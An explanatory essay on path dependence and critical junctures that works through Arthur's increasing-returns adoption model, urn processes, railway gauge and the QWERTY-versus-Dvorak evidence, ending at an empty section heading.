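# Critical junctures and path dependence as models of when choices lock in

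## What path dependence, lock-in and critical junctures mean

A process is path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on starting conditions and fundamentals such as costs, preferences and technology. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, largely to explain how a market can settle on one technology and stay with it. Political scientists use a related idea, the critical juncture, which is a relatively short period in which actors' choices are unusually likely to determine a long-lasting outcome. Both ideas concern how a choice at one time can shape what people can do decades later.

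### The side of the road

The simplest illustration comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), who imagined in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* an island where people acquire cars at about the same time. They can drive on the left or the right, and nobody prefers either. At first the proportions on each side are fairly random. But the more drivers keep to the left, the more reason the next driver has to keep left, and the same goes for the right. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it, and eventually every car is on that side. Arthur compared such a starting position to a pencil balanced on its point, which will certainly fall, though nobody can say which way.

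Driving on either side of the road has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more drivers adopt it. On the island, the gain comes from other people using the same convention, which economists call a network effect. Arthur mentions another kind of increasing return, learning by using, as when supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once their designers had experience from flights. Many technologies have diminishing returns instead, and an early lead then tends to shrink. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because suitable dam sites run short.

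Once everyone drives on the left, the island is in lock-in. The choice persists because leaving it has become too difficult or unlikely, even if people would now prefer an alternative. The switching cost is what a user, firm or state must give up to move from one option to another. On the first morning, a driver can change sides without giving anything up. A year later, changing sides means driving into oncoming traffic, and Arthur notes that small inducements to individual drivers would probably achieve nothing. A locked-in outcome is not necessarily bad, since left and right may serve the island equally well. But the winning side need not be the better one, so superiority is a poor explanation of why it won.

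Arthur calls a process ergodic if different sequences of small events very probably lead to the same result. For example, a run of heads at the start of a million coin tosses barely changes the final proportion of heads. The island is non-ergodic because early events are not averaged away, so different histories end in different places. The events Arthur suggests might have been decisive include a dog running into the road and the timing of some traffic lights.

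The outcome is also contingent, meaning that more than one was possible and prior causes did not determine which would occur. Arthur, however, defines "historical small events" as events outside an observer's knowledge, and he grants that someone with infinitely detailed information about the dog, the drivers and the lights could presumably have predicted which side of the road the drivers would use. In his sense, then, a contingent outcome still has causes, but they are not among the costs and preferences that an economist would normally put into a model.

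### Two claims about history

People who call a process path dependent may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that earlier events affect later ones. The strong claim is that an early event selected one of several stable outcomes, and that a different event would have led to another lasting outcome.

The political scientist Paul Pierson found both meanings in use when he brought the economists' idea into his own field. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) cited William Sewell's broad definition, that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones, and remarked that it may be a loose and not very helpful assertion. He preferred Margaret Levi's narrower definition, in which path dependence must mean that once a country has started down a track, the costs of reversal are very high. Levi compares this to climbing a tree,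 where a climber can move from one branch to another but tends to follow the one on which she began. Her definition captures the durability in the strong claim, but whether another path was ever possible needs separate evidence.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes processes in which the past affects the outcome in a given period from processes in which it affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. Most political processes are of the first kind. In early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat in one period depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each man held it about equally often. Page suggests that the westward expansion of the United States may have been similar. Which regions filled up in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but people would eventually have gone from Ohio to California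 even without a gold strike.

Page also cites a theorem about systems that have a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route, however improbable, from any state to any other. The long-run distribution of such a system is the same whatever happened early on. Anyone who makes the strong claim that an early event settled the long run must therefore show that one of these assumptions fails: the rules changed, there are infinitely many states, or some route closed for good. Page acknowledges that when the number of states is very large, the long run may take so long to arrive that the theorem is no use for prediction. A choice can then hold for any period people care about even though an exit exists in principle, which is a good reason to count "too unlikely" as well as "too costly" in the definition of lock-in.

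Evidence of increasing returns does not establish the strong claim either. Page shows this with an urn of maroon and brown balls. Drawing either colour makes that colour likelier next time, but the boost for brown grows so much faster that brown takes over on practically every run. He thinks the early car industry may have been similar. Steam, electric and petrol cars all gained from wider use, but a farmer could carry petrol in a can, and most Americans lived in the country, so petrol would probably win almost every time if history ran again. Arthur had argued instead that petrol gained a small lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day, and that steam might well have proved preferable had engineers developed it properly. Their disagreement is hard to settle from the historical record because it concerns what would have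 happened in other runs of history.

Where the past does matter, it can matter in different ways, and Page gives each a name:

- Under state dependence, only the present condition counts, however it came about. A central bank that set its interest rate by a fixed rule from current inflation would be an example.
- Under path dependence in Page's strict sense, the order of past outcomes can count too. He coins "phat dependence" (an anagram) for the case in which the set of past outcomes matters but their order does not. A juror who merely tallies the opinions already voiced is phat-dependent, and one who also minds who spoke first is path-dependent.
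- Under early path dependence, only the history up to some date counts, as when investors start to copy one another after a few purchases in a row.
- Under recent path dependence, only the last few periods count, as with voters who judge a government on its latest record.

The island is an odd case under this strict vocabulary, because the next driver's choice depends on how many cars are on each side, not on the order in which they got there. Order matters earlier, when it affects which side gets ahead. The same chance events can make the left win if those favouring the left happen first, or the right win if those favouring the right do. Lock-in of this kind is closest to early path dependence.

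### Where the two literatures came from

Economists had long known that increasing returns make outcomes hard to predict. Alfred Marshall concluded in his *Principles* that one of several firms with falling costs would eventually prevail, but he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Arthur's 1983 working paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria made it possible to model this indeterminacy. Paul David's article on the QWERTY typewriter keyboard followed in 1985, and Arthur's journal version in 1989. According to Puffert, an economic historian who wrote an encyclopedia article on the subject, Arthur drew an analogy with positive feedback in the natural sciences, while David built on older economic work about technical systems whose parts have to fit together.

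Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, illustrates what David meant by path dependence. The British engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. Puffert explains this persistence with three conditions from David's early articles. Wheels must fit the track, so a railway that replaces one has to match the other. A railway gains from sharing a gauge with its neighbours, because trains can then run on both networks. The investment is also hard to undo, which creates switching costs. No single company could profitably abandon the standard on its own, even though nobody had chosen it for the world.

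In 1967 Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to three "crucial junctures" in each nation's history, and described the results as frozen. A year later the sociologist Stinchcombe worked out the causal structure behind such freezing, a loop in which an outcome keeps reproducing itself. The best-known treatment of the "critical juncture" is Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier's *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (1991), a study of how eight Latin American states first brought organised labour into politics. It defined critical junctures as periods of significant change that typically take distinct forms in different countries and are hypothesised to produce distinct legacies. A legacy is the lasting outcome of a juncture, and a reproduction mechanism is whatever keeps that outcome in place after its original causes are gone.

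Political scientists still dispute parts of this definition, including whether a juncture must be contingent. They agree more that it must leave a legacy. As Collier and Munck (2017) write in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, "no legacy, no critical juncture." People living through a crisis therefore can't be sure that it is a critical juncture.

Political scientists have since borrowed the ideas of lock-in and increasing returns from David and Arthur, and Pierson argued at length for doing so. But the economic and political models were built for different kinds of situation. Arthur assumes a large number of adopters and technologies that are open to all, with no owner who can promote or manipulate them. The outcome emerges from many small choices and depends partly on who happens to choose when. Politics has fewer and larger players. *The Study of Critical Junctures*, published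 by Capoccia and Kelemen in 2007, describes a short period in which the economic, cultural and organisational influences on political action weaken. Powerful actors then have a wider range of plausible choices, and their decisions could have much larger consequences, so the element of chance lies in what a few people decide.

The economists' model is best at explaining why an outcome lasts, including one that nobody chose, while the political model is better at explaining when somebody had a real choice. Capoccia and Kelemen complained that their colleagues had adopted many concepts for what happens after a juncture but very few for the juncture itself.

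### Five conditions for a durably consequential decision

Together, these bodies of work suggest a test for whether a single decision will matter for a long time. The list is a synthesis and does not appear in this form in any of them.

1. Open alternatives: more than one outcome was possible when the decision fell, and earlier causes had not already settled it. This comes from the political literature.
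2. A choice by few actors: some identifiable person or small group could have decided otherwise, and the outcome turned on it. This also comes from politics.
3. Reinforcement: the chosen option becomes more attractive, or its supporters stronger, as time passes. This is the economists' increasing returns.
4. Costly reversal: switching costs are high enough to deter people who would now prefer something else. This too comes from economics.
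5. Survival of outside shocks: the outcome lasts through wars, slumps, new technologies or changes of government that might have ended it. This comes from studies of persistence, a mostly quantitative line of historical research that Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, describe as testing for effects over long periods.

A case can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Arthur's island has open alternatives, reinforcement and costly reversal, but no decision by a few, so it is a clear case of path dependence in which no single choice explains the outcome. Reversal can also be costly without reinforcement, as when an owner keeps running an obsolete machine because the purchase price is already spent. Replacing the machine is expensive, but nothing strengthens its position. Puffert regards this as the trivial form of path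 dependence because it ends when the machine wears out, whereas Stephenson's gauge has outlived all of its original equipment.

Survival of shocks is on the list partly because an outcome can persist for a more ordinary reason. Stinchcombe contrasted self-reproducing outcomes with the effects of "constant causes", which persist because the cause is still operating. Collier and Munck give the example of Latin American miners and oil workers in isolated export enclaves, who were commonly prone to strike. If they kept striking, the reason could be their continuing isolation rather than a legacy of how the state had once treated their unions. A shock that removes the suspected constant cause helps to tell the two apart, since a true legacy should remain.

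Even a true legacy may be less secure than the term "lock-in" suggests. Collier and Munck, drawing on Stanley Lieberson and Thad Dunning, point out that a legacy has to reproduce itself repeatedly, and that its chance of lasting falls with every repetition, even if each one is likely to succeed. An institution with a 95 per cent chance of surviving any given decade has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 36 per cent chance of lasting two.

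## How increasing returns turn an early lead into lock-in

The drivers on Arthur's island show that a chance lead can grow until nobody can undo it. In the rest of the same 1983 paper, Arthur calculated how big the lead has to be, how long a market takes to reach it, and how likely each side is to win, using a model simple enough to work through by hand. He writes in *Increasing Returns*, a short account on his web page, that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it.

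### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People replace their old equipment one at a time, as it wears out. Each must choose A or B at that moment, because nobody can do without a machine, and each keeps the chosen version for good. Half of the adopters, whom Arthur labels type R, prefer A when the two technologies are equally widespread. The other half, type S, prefer B. An adopter's benefit from a technology also depends on how many people have already chosen it.

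| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

In the table, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of each technology, and a_R is what an R-type would get from A if nobody else had chosen it. R-types naturally prefer A, so a_R is larger than b_R. S-types naturally prefer B, so b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s are what each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. Returns are increasing if r and s are positive, constant if they are zero, and diminishing if they are negative.

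Several mechanisms could make r and s positive, and Castaldi and Dosi survey many of them in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*. A chemical plant's output grows with the volume of its vessels while its capital cost grows with their surface area, so larger plants cost less per unit of output. Information costs a lot to produce once and can then serve any number of people. Engineers also build on what they learned from earlier versions. Users may gain directly from one another, a network effect for which Puffert cites the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, who wrote about it from 1985 onwards. Arthur's model combines all these gains into a single number per adopter, though some run out sooner than others.

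Arthur then imagines an observer who knows everything, including every payoff, except the order in which people's old machines fail. To this observer, the next adopter is equally likely to be an R or an S. The order of arrival plays the same role as the dog and the traffic lights in the island example. Every run of the model begins with no adopters of either technology, so different outcomes can only come from events along the way.

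### How large a lead is enough

Let d be A's lead, n_A − n_B. An S-type gives up B for A when a_S + s·n_A is at least as large as b_S + s·n_B. Rearranging gives the lead at which this happens:

d = (b_S − a_S) / s

By the same reasoning, an R-type gives up A for B when B's lead reaches (a_R − b_R) / r, or in terms of A's lead:

d = −(a_R − b_R) / r

In both cases the critical lead is the strength of the natural preference divided by what each extra adopter adds.

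Suppose that a_R and b_S are 10, b_R and a_S are 8, and r and s are 0.1. Each type then values its favourite by 2 more than the alternative, and each adopter adds 0.1, so a lead of 20 cancels the preference. At exactly 20 the disappointed type is indifferent, and the calculations below assume that indifferent people follow the majority. (If they kept to their own preference, the critical lead would be 21.)

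While d is between −20 and 20, every R-type chooses A and every S-type chooses B, so d follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal probability. When d reaches 20, S-types start to choose A as well, and every later adopter adds to A's lead. The two limits are absorbing barriers, because the walk cannot leave once it has reached one. If increasing returns never level off, the walk reaches one of them with probability one.

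A random walk moves away from its start slowly, because its typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The average time to reach a barrier is the product of the distances to the two barriers, here 20 × 20, or 400 adoptions. About half of runs lock in within 300 adoptions, and about 6 per cent have still not locked in after 1,000.

At the moment of lock-in, the winning technology has only a small lead. If A locks in at the 400th adoption, 210 people have chosen it and 190 have chosen B, which gives A a market share of 52.5 per cent. By the 10,000th adoption, A's share is about 98 per cent. Someone who waited for one technology to dominate the market would recognise lock-in long after it had happened.

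### The chance that each technology wins

The probability that A wins can be calculated as in the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet on coin tosses until one runs out of money. Let P(d) be A's chance of winning when its lead is d. The next adopter moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so P(d) is the average of P(d + 1) and P(d − 1). This holds everywhere between the barriers only if P rises in equal steps, from 0 at B's barrier to 1 at A's. A's chance is therefore its distance from B's barrier divided by the distance between the barriers.

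With no lead, A's chance of lock-in is 20/40, or 50 per cent. A head start of 5 adopters raises it to 25/40, or 62.5 per cent, even though the market may eventually have millions. A head start of 15 raises it to 87.5 per cent.

For any payoffs, a run that starts from zero is (a_R − b_R)/r steps from B's barrier and (b_S − a_S)/s steps from A's. Dividing the first distance by the sum of the two, and multiplying top and bottom by r·s, gives the probability that A wins:

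s(a_R − b_R) / [s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)]

The scanned copy of the 1983 paper appears to print a different numerator, r(a_S − b_S), and to use a_S − b_S in the denominator as well. That can't be right, because it would make the denominator zero in the worked example. Reversing the sign of a_S − b_S gives an expression that makes sense, but it is the chance that B wins. An online exposition, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, similarly swaps A and B, and its equal-odds formula for A gives A a smaller chance the further ahead A is.

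The general formula also covers the case where one group cares more than the other. If S-types value B at 18 instead of 10, their preference is worth 10, and A needs a lead of 100 to overcome it. B still needs a lead of only 20. A's chance of winning falls to one in six, so the technology with the more committed supporters usually wins. When A does win, the outcome is worse overall, because for the same number of earlier adopters, one R and one S together get 8 less from A than from B.

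The online exposition also gives the gambler's-ruin formula for a market in which R-types arrive more often than S-types. If R-types are 55 per cent of arrivals and the barriers are at ±20, A wins about 98 per cent of the time. If each adopter adds 0.5 to returns instead of 0.1, the barriers move in to ±4 and A wins only about 69 per cent of the time. Chance has the most influence when returns increase steeply, because a short run of one type is enough to settle the market. When returns increase gently, the technology that a small majority prefers nearly always wins, and the result is almost as predictable as Page supposed the petrol car's victory was.

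### Diminishing and constant returns

Changing the sign of r and s reverses what happens at the barriers. If each adopter lowers a technology's payoff by 0.1, as when the technology uses up a scarce input, R-types leave A once A leads by 20, and S-types leave B once B leads by 20. At either limit, both types choose the technology with fewer users and the lead shrinks again, so the barriers are called reflecting. The lead can never be much more than 20, so after 10,000 adoptions neither technology has more than about 50.1 per cent of the market. With constant returns there are no barriers, because everyone follows their own preference. The typical lead after 10,000 adoptions is about 100, which puts the shares within about half a percentage point of equality.

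Arthur compared the three regimes on efficiency, flexibility, predictability and ergodicity (defined earlier). He called an outcome efficient if nobody adopts an option while the process leaves one with a higher payoff unexplored. It is flexible if an arbitrarily small change in payoffs, at any stage, would still alter some later choices. It is predictable if the observer can make forecasts that come ever closer to the actual market share.

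| Returns | Barriers | Efficient | Flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Reflecting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | Absorbing | Not necessarily | No | No | No |

Under constant returns, the market is inflexible simply because a tiny subsidy doesn't persuade anyone to give up the technology they prefer. Under increasing returns, an observer knows that one technology will take practically the whole market, and knows the probability that it will be A, but can't predict which one it will be, even with full information about payoffs.

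Adoption can be inefficient even without randomness. Suppose all adopters are alike, technology A gives each a benefit of 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B gives 8 plus 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 100 adoptions, the next person gets 20 from A. If the first hundred had chosen B, the next would get 38 from it, but with no users B still gives only 8. All but the earliest adopters are worse off than they could have been. Arthur's explanation is that each person takes the best version on offer, and no market exists in which later users could pay earlier ones to develop the less advanced technology. The model does not show whether such losses are common or whether anyone could have avoided them.

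### The policy window

A government that prefers B can influence the market for much less money at the start than later. Once A has locked in, an S-type gets 0.1d − 2 more from A than from B, where d is A's lead, so the government must pay a subsidy of that size to win S-types back. The subsidy is 2 when A leads by 40 and 8 when A leads by 100, and it grows as long as people keep adopting A.

Even that subsidy would only restore the S-types' original behaviour. R-types would still choose A, and the lead would go back to being a random walk. In the worked example, a subsidy to B moves both barriers up by ten times its size. The effect of a subsidy of 2.1 then depends almost entirely on when the government offers it:

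- If the government offers it before anyone has adopted, both types choose B immediately. After 20 adoptions B has locked in, and the government can withdraw the subsidy having spent 42.
- If it offers the same subsidy when A is 40 ahead, S-types return to B but A's barrier is only one step away, at 41. B's is 39 steps away, at 1, so B has one chance in forty.

Raising the subsidy to 4 would give B an even chance from the same position, and raising it above 6 would make every adopter choose B. Arthur concluded that in a market with increasing returns, small subsidies do not bring back an excluded option, while large ones drive out the dominant option. He gave the example of a government that tries to keep road and rail freight in balance when the cost of each falls with traffic. The government is on what he called a "razor-edge", because there is no stable balance between the two.

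Arthur thought a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market towards it at the outset. But a government may not know which technology deserves its support, and he cited the controversy over solar energy subsidies as evidence that eventual returns are hard to judge. He also saw problems with two remedies that try to encourage exploration instead of picking a winner. The first is to give early adopters a limited right to compensation from later ones, rather like a patent. A narrow right is easy to get around, while one that covered a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, would discourage others from exploring it. Alternatively, the state could pay people to try promising but unpopular options, though exploring many unknown paths would be costly.

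### How strong the feedback has to be

A process in which each success makes another more likely need not end in monopoly. A simple example is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied with F. Eggenberger in 1923. It begins with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red ball added makes red more likely on the next draw.

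Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, recall Pólya's proof that the share of red balls settles at a random value, with every share between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. The share has a one in ten chance of ending between 45 and 55 per cent, and the same chance of ending above 90 per cent. A complete monopoly has probability zero.

The chance of adding a red ball to the urn always equals the current share of red. If the urn is 60 per cent red, 60 per cent of additions will be red on average, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. Individual draws still change it, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills. The first few draws therefore have a lasting effect without making either colour take over. But an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour usually stays within about five percentage points of an even split, because each early draw changes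 the proportions only slightly.

Monopoly requires the leader's chance of making the next gain to exceed its current share. Arthur and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical reaction equivalent to drawing three balls from an urn and adding one of the majority colour. If 60 per cent of the balls are red, red is the majority in about 65 per cent of draws, so its share tends to rise. At 80 per cent, it is the majority in about 90 per cent of draws. An even split is a fixed point, meaning that the share has no tendency to move from it, but it is unstable because any departure tends to grow. The only stable fixed points are 0 and 100 per cent, and red's share ends at one of them.

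Arthur's two-technology model has this strong kind of feedback. In a market of 10,000 adopters, a technology with a 50.1 per cent share already leads by 20 adopters, and from then on it gets every new adopter. If each new adopter instead copies a randomly chosen earlier one, the feedback is weaker, as in Pólya's urn, and both technologies survive.

Even weaker feedback can remove the effect of history altogether. Arthur and colleagues describe an industry in which existing firms spin off new ones. If every new firm stays in its parent's region, the regions behave like colours in Pólya's urn, and their final shares depend on early luck. But if every region has some chance of sending a new firm to every other, the regional shares converge on a single pattern whatever happened at the start. With two regions and a 10 per cent chance that a new firm moves to the other one, the shares converge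 on an even split, but very slowly. The expected imbalance between the regions falls only to about a quarter of its size when the number of firms grows a thousandfold.

*Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence* (Bassanini and Dosi, 1998) uses differences in the speed of convergence to explain why markets with network effects rarely have stable shares. In its urn models, a market can approach monopoly faster than it can approach any split in which both technologies survive. A stable split takes so long to form that conditions usually change first. This implies that a long-lived monopoly is weaker evidence of inevitable lock-in than it seems, because markets heading towards a stable split would seldom reach it in time for anyone to observe it.

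### Where the model breaks

Several of Arthur's results depend on deliberately simple assumptions, one of which is that r and s never decline. But learning tends to run out, and as Castaldi and Dosi note, increasing returns can end long before diminishing returns begin. Suppose that each technology in the worked example stops improving after its hundredth adopter. A lead of 20 then causes lock-in only if it occurs while the trailing technology has at most 80 adopters, which happens in about 27 per cent of runs. In the other runs, the difference in payoffs stays too small to change anyone's choice, and the two types keep buying different technologies indefinitely.

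Returns can also increase forever without producing a monopoly if the barriers move apart quickly enough. If payoffs rise with the natural logarithm of the number of users, every doubling adds the same amount, and switching depends on the ratio between the two groups of users rather than the difference. An S-type whose preference for B is worth 2 will switch to A only when A has about 7.4 times as many users. When B has three users, a lead of about 20 is enough, but when B has 1,000, A needs a lead of almost 6,400. A random walk very rarely reaches a barrier that recedes this fast, so the two technologies share the market unless one has an exceptional run of adopters at the very beginning.

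Arthur acknowledged that widening barriers could prevent lock-in, but many readers drew the simpler lesson that unlimited increasing returns lead to monopoly. Bassanini and Dosi attribute this to a misreading of his model, and prove that unlimited increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for monopoly. As the two variations above illustrate, a monopoly can still emerge when returns stop increasing at the hundredth adopter, and can fail to emerge when they increase without limit.

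The variety of users matters as much as the shape of the returns. With only two types of user, everyone of a given type switches at the same lead. If preferences vary continuously, people switch gradually as the lead grows, and a few with unusual needs may never switch. Arthur's example is cotton spinning, where ring and mule machines shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well with only a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers differed in the cotton they could get. In *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, Bassanini and Dosi (1999) argue that the long-run result depends on the strength of increasing returns relative to differences among adopters. Dalle (1997), in *Heterogeneity vs. externalities in technological competition*, likewise finds that this balance decides the outcome when people respond to those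 near them, and that the change from one kind of market to another is abrupt, like a phase transition in physics.

The two-type model also leaves out adopters' expectations about the future. Adopters have to choose when their old machine fails, and later adoptions do not affect the version they bought. That is reasonable for a steam engine but not for a telephone or a file format, whose value depends on who else will use it. If R-types believe that B will end up far ahead, they choose B even when the two technologies are level, and the belief comes true even though B had no lead. Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that rational expectations about other people's choices can worsen the tendency to lock in.

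Expectations can also work against an early leader, because its lead in users depends on people believing it will last. Fontana (2008), in *Competing technologies and market dominance*, studied how Fast Ethernet became the dominant standard for high-speed connections in local computer networks. In his account, buyers' consistently unfavourable expectations about the early leader's technology cancelled out its head start. New kinds of buyers with particular applications in mind then weakened its position further, especially where they already knew a competing version well.

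Finally, A and B have no owners in the model, and an owner could use price cuts as a government uses subsidies. In the worked example, the owner of B could capture the market by giving the first 20 customers a discount of just over 2, provided that the owner of A did not respond. B's owner would profit later, because an owner whose technology leads by 100 can charge nearly 8 more than its rival and keep every customer. Both owners would therefore have reason to compete hard for early adopters, and the one with more money or patience might win. The order in which customers happen to arrive would matter less and the two firms' decisions much more, which brings the case closer to a choice by a few actors. Spulber, an economist who rejects the idea of technology lock-in, goes further, arguing that markets coordinate adoption effectively because participants have incentives to choose well.

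Ownership can also weaken the feedback. Kaniovski and Pflug model a market in which prices depend on market share and buyers' tastes vary over a range from −a to a. If the prices p_A and p_B differ by less than a, the chance that the next buyer chooses A is (p_B − p_A + a) / 2a. With a equal to 10, A attracts 70 per cent of buyers when it is 4 cheaper than B, but only 30 per cent when it is 4 more expensive. A leader that raises its price as its share grows therefore sends customers to its rival, and a market that would otherwise tip can end up shared. In *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (1991), Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski use related urn models and likewise find that the final division of the market depends on the pricing policies of the firms that own the technologies.

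## What the QWERTY keyboard does and does not show

Arthur's model explains how a small early lead could settle a market. Whether chance has settled any real market this way is a historical question, and the case economists have argued over most is the typewriter keyboard. Its usual layout, QWERTY, is named after the first six letters of the top row. Paul David used it in 1985 to introduce economists to path dependence, and critics of the idea later made the example their main target.

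### David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in October 1867. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls him the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. Each character sat at the end of a metal typebar, which swung up and struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see it. If the typist hit two keys in quick succession, their typebars could clash and jam. Every later stroke then printed the same letter again, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes began with the keys in alphabetical order. Urged on by his financial backer, James Densmore, he spent about six years improving the machine, rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the clashes.

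In March 1873 Densmore placed the manufacturing rights with E. Remington and Sons, an arms maker, whose mechanics nearly completed the layout within a few months. One of their changes moved R into the top row. According to David, this let salesmen impress customers by quickly typing "type writer" using only that row.

The machine cost $125 and reached the market during a depression. By 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy, and annual production was still only 1,200 in 1881. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors had already found ways to avoid jams. Thomas Edison patented a print wheel in 1872, and Lucien Crandall's typewriter of 1879 carried its type on a revolving sleeve. The Hammond and Blickensderfer machines, which also had no typebars, came with a keyboard called the "Ideal". Its home row, where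 a typist's fingers rest, held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

By the mid-1890s the American industry was moving towards a typewriter with a four-row QWERTY keyboard, known as "the Universal". Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer this keyboard as an alternative to the Ideal layout. David emphasises that the industry settled on QWERTY just as better engineering was removing the mechanical reason for it.

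### Why makers adapted machines to typists

The decisive change, in David's view, was touch typing, in which typists memorise the positions of the keys and no longer hunt for each letter. It appeared in the late 1880s, and he says that its developers fitted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. Three conditions, the same ones that held for railway gauge, then favoured a single standard:

- Technical interrelatedness tied machines to skills. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if trained typists knew its keyboard, and a typist's training was worth more if employers owned matching machines.
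- Economies of scale arose in the system as a whole. Each QWERTY machine that an office bought gave the next typist more reason to learn QWERTY, and each new QWERTY typist made the machines cheaper to use, because employers could find operators more easily. Typing schools had a similar reason to teach the commonest layout.
- Investment was quasi-irreversible because a typist could not easily exchange one set of memorised positions for another.

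The first two conditions together produce a network effect among people who never bargained as a group. The third is a switching cost, which fell almost entirely on typists. Engineering improvements were making keyboards cheaper to change, while the growing number of trained typists made the skills more expensive to change. A manufacturer who wanted more customers could therefore switch to QWERTY at little cost, but typists could not cheaply switch to the manufacturer's layout. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

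David linked this story to Arthur's urn models. Typists decided in random order which keyboard to learn, and each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. He also thought that expectations could have increased QWERTY's small lead. He concluded that competition "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system" and that separate decisions by buyers and typists had kept it there.

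This conclusion combines a claim about persistence with a claim about quality. As evidence about quality, David relied mainly on a rival layout from the 1930s, the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard. He wrote that its users held most of the world's speed records, and that wartime experiments by the US Navy had shown that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

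### The evidence for Dvorak

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, designed the Dvorak layout with W. L. Dealey. Shipman, an enthusiast for the layout, explains that Dvorak put the vowels under the left hand and the consonants that most often accompany them under the right. The hands then tend to alternate, so one finger can move into position while another is striking a key.

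Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They summarized their findings for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They began with Dvorak's own studies. Some compared seventh and eighth graders learning Dvorak at a University of Chicago school with students learning QWERTY in ordinary high schools. The groups differed in age and ability, took different tests and had lessons of different lengths. Even so, Dvorak's advantage seemed to shrink as training went on. Time magazine had reported that Chicago children learned twice as fast on Dvorak, though manufacturers had sold only 1,000 of the machines.

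Liebowitz and Margolis tried several national libraries before they found a copy of the Navy report at an organisation called Dvorak International. The report named no authors. In its main experiment, 14 Navy typists retrained on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. Their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75 per cent. In a second experiment, 18 typists took further training on QWERTY, and their average speed rose by 28 per cent from 29 words a minute.

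The comparison is weak. Nobody recorded how the experimenters chose the typists. The Dvorak group typed far more slowly than its members' dexterity scores suggested, so they might have improved a great deal with any training. For the QWERTY group, the report omits dexterity scores, who trained the typists, and whether their machines had also been overhauled.

The experimenters also scored the two groups differently. They measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test to the last, but because three QWERTY typists had scored zero at first, they compared the average of that group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests by itself cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. If so, the gain would otherwise have been about 50 per cent. That is still less than the Dvorak group's 75 per cent, but the difference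 means little because nobody had matched the two groups.

Dvorak also had an interest in the result. He held the patent and had received at least $130,000 from the Carnegie Commission for Education for his earlier research. During the war he was the Navy's leading specialist in time-and-motion studies. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the 1944 experiment himself.

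Strong carried out his own test in 1956 for the US General Services Administration. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training on Dvorak while ten QWERTY typists of matched skill took extra QWERTY training, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of conversion and should give its typists more QWERTY training.

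Liebowitz and Margolis regard Strong's study as the most compelling evidence against Dvorak. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters have objected that the two economists left out relevant facts about Strong. But even if Strong was impartial, the first phase of his study measured the cost of switching, which David's theory predicts will be high. An office could have been right to keep QWERTY in 1956 even if a different choice in 1890 would have been better. The second phase bears more directly on quality, but it had only ten people on each side, and one group had recently given up typing habits built over a working life, so it could hardly have detected an advantage of a few per cent.

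Later retraining studies gave results closer to Strong's than to the Navy's. After 104 hours of training on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6 per cent faster than they had been on QWERTY. After 100 hours, typists at Oregon State University in 1978 had reached at most 97.6 per cent of their old speed. Neither study had a comparison group training on QWERTY, and Strong had pointed out that experienced typists also improve on QWERTY with more practice.

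### What a small advantage is worth

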